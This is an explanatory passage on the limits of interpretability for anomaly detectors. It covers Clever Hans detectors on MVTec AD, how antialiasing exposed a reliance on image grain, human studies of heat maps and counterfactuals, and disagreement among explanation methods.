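Superposition, where it occurs, causes a worse problem. It relies on certain features rarely appearing together, and an anomaly may be one of those rare combinations. Suppose a network stores five features in two neurons, as arrows of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. An input then contains two features that never occurred together in training, and their arrows lie on either side of a third feature's arrow. Their sum points along the third arrow, with a length of 2 × cos 72° ≈ 0.62. A later layer would detect the absent third feature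 at a strength of 0.62 and each of the two present features at only 0.19. An explanation based on the features' names would describe something that isn't in the input. It would still be faithful in one sense, because later layers would receive the same wrong signal.

How far an activation is from normal also affects whether the neuron's description applies. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise for strong activations. RangeAD with σ = 1% counts only activations below the 1st percentile or above the 99th, but its percentiles come from different data, so an activation it counts may still be too weak for the description to apply. For example, a neuron that barely responds to good bottles might have a 99th percentile of 0.4 on the production line, while its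 strong activations on general photographs begin at 6. RangeAD would then count an activation of 0.5 as out of range, though it is far too weak for the description to cover.

The texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens show that a description can hold beyond the range of ordinary data. But the model wrote those texts to fit the descriptions, so they show that more of the described thing produces more activation without ruling out other causes. An engineer investigating an anomaly needs to rule out other causes, because the engineer starts with an activation and has to infer what produced it.

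testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and proposes harder ones. They include gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and glitch tokens, which are rare strings that make language models behave strangely. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation allows better predictions of the model's behaviour than simply reading the prompt. For a bottle, the equivalent would be to give one group of inspectors the photograph and another group the photograph with the names of the neurons behind the alarm. If both groups found the fault equally often, the names would have added nothing.

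An engineer could check the names before involving any inspectors. If the descriptions come from general photographs, someone who can't see the activations could mark which descriptions fit each of 200 good bottles and 200 faulty ones. The engineer would then compare these marks with the activations and calculate F1 separately for each group. If F1 is 0.9 for the good bottles and 0.4 for the faulty ones, the names are reliable only when there is no alarm to explain. The faulty bottles should include several kinds of defect, since a neuron whose description works for chips may respond to discoloured glass for a reason that nobody has described.

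## When a detector is right for the wrong reason

A correct description of the neurons behind an alarm may show that the detector was right for a poor reason. For example, the neurons that led it to reject a cracked bottle may respond to grain in the photograph. The description then explains the alarm but doesn't justify it, because grain in a photograph is not a good reason to reject a bottle.

A detector can also raise a false alarm for a good reason, for example when a hair stuck to the glass looks just like a crack. Whether a reason is good depends on which fault the detector is meant to find. Printed letters are relevant to a misprinted label, but not to a chipped rim.

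### Clever Hans detectors

Researchers call a model that gives right answers for wrong reasons a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching people's unintended gestures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for this effect in three kinds of detector, including an autoencoder. They divided each image's anomaly score among its pixels and compared the resulting heat map with an outline of the real defect. They then calculated

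Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

where detection accuracy is the AUROC and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and the outlined defect. On the bottles in MVTec AD, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 95.0% and a Clever Hans score of 69.1 points, so its explanation accuracy was only about 26%. One bottle had a large patch of contamination in the middle, but its anomaly score came from fine details near the edge. The autoencoder could reproduce the contamination more easily than the normal pattern around it.

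A high Clever Hans score doesn't prove that a detector relies on something irrelevant. If a detector relies only on a quarter of the defect's pixels and weights them equally, the cosine is 0.5. With a perfect AUROC, its Clever Hans score would be 50 points.

### Grain in the photographs

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) later tested what happens when the irrelevant detail disappears. Its main detector, D2Neighbors, has no neurons. It compares a new photograph pixel by pixel with stored photographs of good products and adds up the squared differences. The score is roughly the distance to the closest stored photographs. The researchers kept only the five MVTec AD products on which this simple method worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

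Heat maps showed that most of the score came from the real defects, but some came from the background. To find out what the detector was responding to there, the researchers broke the same score down by frequency. Gradual changes in brightness across a picture have low frequencies, and fine grain has high ones.

If two neighbouring pixels differ from their stored values by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. We can split it by pixel, into 9 and 1, or by frequency, into a smooth part, ((3 + 1)/√2)² = 8, and a fine part, ((3 − 1)/√2)² = 2. Both splits add up to exactly 10, but only the split by frequency separates grain from broader changes.

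The high-frequency part of the score came from details such as wood stripes, specks on pills and individual toothbrush bristles, which seldom indicate a defect. D2Neighbors does not calculate anything by frequency, so a list of its coordinates, the pixels, would not have revealed this pattern.

The researchers then changed how the software shrank the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. The original method kept only one pixel from each small area, which left jagged edges and grain. The new method blended neighbouring pixels, a technique called antialiasing. The detectors performed worse on the improved pictures. The table gives each detector's F1, which combines precision and recall.

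| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | Original, with blur | New, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The standard version of D2Neighbors had missed 4% of defective products. With the new resizing it missed 26%.

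### Why the test score and the heat map both looked good

Suppose grain adds 6 to the score of every bottle, a scratch adds another 4, and the threshold is 8. Good bottles score 6 and scratched ones score 10, so the detector makes no mistakes. Antialiasing then removes the grain from new photographs but not from the stored ones, which halves the grain's contribution from 6 to 3. Good bottles now score 3 and scratched ones score 7, so the detector misses every scratch.

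The original test couldn't reveal this problem because its photographs had the same grain as the training photographs. AUROC would stay at 100% after the change, since scratched bottles would still score higher than good ones. A new threshold of 5 would solve the problem, but someone would first have to notice it. Kauffmann and colleagues report F1 for the changed photographs, so it isn't clear how much of the real loss a new threshold would recover.

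A heat map could also fail to show it. Suppose the scratch covers 100 pixels that contribute 0.04 each, and the other 50,000 or so contribute 0.00012 each. The background then supplies 6 of the 10 points, but the scratch is more than 300 times as bright on the map, so the detector seems to respond to the scratch alone. The cosine between this map and an outline of the scratch is above 0.99, so the Clever Hans score from the 2020 study would be close to zero.

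Another reason LAKE's heat maps could hide such a problem is that they show where a patch differs from normal, but not whether grain or a scratch caused the difference.

In this example, using absolute differences would make the grain matter more, and using fourth powers would make it almost irrelevant. The real results follow the same order, with F1 falling most for absolute differences and least for fourth powers. But F1 still fell by 0.08 with fourth powers, so faint grain is probably not the whole explanation. Antialiasing also weakens thin defects.

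Thin defects may matter more for PatchCore, which compares features from a neural network instead of pixels. About three quarters of its total loss came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64. The researchers suggest that the bent hairs that make a toothbrush defective became too faint for the network to pick up. If so, PatchCore had been relying on the real defect rather than irrelevant grain. They made no heat maps or frequency splits for PatchCore that could settle this.

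### Removing the bad reason

Blurring every photograph before the detector processed it, during both training and use, brought F1 with the new resizing back to at least 0.92 for every detector. PatchCore's F1 on toothbrushes rose to 0.98, so the blurred photographs still contained enough information to find the bent hairs.

The repair's success supports the diagnosis for D2Neighbors, where the frequency split had already pointed to fine detail. It is weaker evidence for PatchCore, because blurring makes the old and new photographs look more alike and so should help any detector that copes badly with change, whatever the cause. Blurring could also hide defects finer than those in the test.

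Kauffmann and colleagues also repaired a version of CLIP by removing channels. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had the same kind of text logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP's features sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added such a logo to every picture. They then removed the early-layer channels that responded most strongly to text. With five channels removed, accuracy was 85.2% without the logos and 85.0% with them. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%.

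Knowing about individual channels can help an engineer. Here, the channels had a known role, and removing them fixed a specific fault. But the researchers first discovered the problem by tracing similarity back to the photographs, where anyone could see that a logo was irrelevant. They could not have learned this from a list of five numbered channels. LAKE uses a different version of CLIP, so its channels may not have the same weakness.

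### Do heat maps help inspectors?

An inspector usually can't retrain the detector and has to decide what to do with one product. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether heat maps help with this decision. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each checked 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose 26 of them to see a heat map as well.

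They ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal images.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
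| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heat maps improved balanced accuracy in both groups without slowing people down. The 95% confidence interval for the factory workers' improvement was 3.3 to 12.0 percentage points. The workers followed the AI more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong.

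The radiologists' results are less reassuring, because with heat maps they followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their balanced accuracy still rose because the AI was usually right. The results don't suggest that heat maps helped radiologists recognise a bad prediction, although the AI made only five mistakes in each set of images, so the figures for overruling it are based on very few cases.

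One possible reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the highlighted spot against the picture of a faultless board. A missing component is easy to confirm this way, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may still be ambiguous.

The experiments don't show whether people benefited from knowing the AI's reasons or from knowing where to look. A circle drawn around the defect by someone who knew nothing about the AI might have helped just as much. Giving a separate group such circles would test this.

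Pointing people to one place can also have drawbacks. In an eye-tracking study of quality control, *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2024), participants spent less time searching the rest of a mould and looked at the fault less often, though the effect varied greatly between people. If a heat map highlights harmless grain, an inspector may overlook a crack a few centimetres away.

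Making an explanation easier to read doesn't solve this. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including a heat map from the circuit-board experiment, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. But the study didn't measure whether people made better decisions with the text. The text for the circuit-board heat map also mentioned that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy to 96.3%, which could have increased trust without helping anyone understand the alarm.

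None of these studies showed people the neurons behind a decision. The factory's detector had no neurons to show, because it measured how similar each photograph was to pictures of faultless boards. The benefit of its heat maps therefore isn't evidence that lists of neurons would help inspectors.

### When six explanations disagree

A security analyst may get different explanations for the same alarm, depending on the explanation method. *AnomalyAID* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied six methods to the same detector and the same flagged network connection, and compared the five features that each ranked as most important. The lists differed widely, and those from two common methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, had no features in common. SHAP counted the traffic's source address as evidence against the detector's decision, while another method counted it as evidence in favour.

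Their remedy is to compare explanations at two levels. One method finds the ten features that mattered most for the individual connection. Another finds the ten that matter most for a whole cluster of similar connections, by shuffling each feature's values and measuring how much the predictions suffer. The similarity of the two lists is

2 × number of shared features / total length of both lists

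AnomalyAID treats the explanation as reliable if this exceeds 0.6, so at least seven of the ten features must match.

Requiring the two methods to agree can filter out some random errors, but both could produce the same bad explanation, such as one based on the addresses of particular computers in the training data. It could also reject a correct explanation of an unusual attack, because the features that revealed the attack may not matter for the rest of its cluster. Analysts often need explanations most for alarms about unusual attacks.

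Yuan and colleagues also used a more direct test. They replaced the features an explanation marked as important with average values from the opposite class, normal or malicious, and counted how often the detector changed its decision. By this measure, their method did best on two of three datasets. An analyst could apply the same test to the conflicting lists for a single alarm. If replacing LIME's five features stops the alarm and replacing DeepLIFT's five does not, LIME's list better identifies what controls this decision. If both stop it, the analyst has two workable explanations. The test still can't show whether the features are a good reason to suspect an attack.

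### What would have to change for the alarm to stop?

A counterfactual explanation answers this question directly. It usually gives the smallest change that would make the input pass as normal. Formally, for an input x with an anomaly score above the threshold τ, it looks for the x′ that

minimises the distance from x to x′, subject to S(x′) ≤ τ

For a payment, the answer might be "this would have passed if the amount had been below £900". The operator can see from this how far the amount would have to fall, which a score split over input columns doesn't show.

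Several different changes may each make a row pass. With a threshold of 1, the mistyped row (3, 1) from the TCCM example would pass if the first value fell to 2 or the second rose to 2. Some changes are impossible or useless, such as giving a customer a different date of birth. For photographs, the smallest change might be a faint pattern of pixels that nobody could see. Engineers therefore usually need to restrict the search to realistic changes.

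Counterfactuals suit security work because they suggest what to investigate, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). For example, if a counterfactual shows that an alert would have had a lower priority without a match on a list of known threats, the analyst can check whether that list is up to date.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared counterfactuals with other styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

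| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions than a confidence display or a written reason alone, but they took the most time and effort. The difference between the two best styles was not statistically significant. Less experienced participants tended to trust written reasons too much.

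The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four styles was better than no explanation. Participants made only 96 decisions with each style, and counterfactuals led written reasons by about seven decisions. The recommendations came from a fixed template based on a language model, so the experiment tested how people use explanations but not whether the explanations faithfully described a working detector.

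An engineer can also find a bad reason by checking more than one counterfactual. In the earlier example, the scratched bottle scored 10, with 6 points from grain and 4 from the scratch, and the threshold was 8. Removing the scratch would lower the score to 6 and stop the alarm. Resizing the photograph with antialiasing would lower the score to 7 and also stop the alarm, even though the scratch would still be there. An inspector who heard only about the first change would conclude that the detector had found the scratch and was working properly.

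An engineer could therefore test a detector without first identifying any neurons, by making changes that should not matter, such as using a different resizing method or slightly brighter light, and counting how many correct alarms disappear. If many do, the engineer can then look for the channels responsible, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with the text logos.
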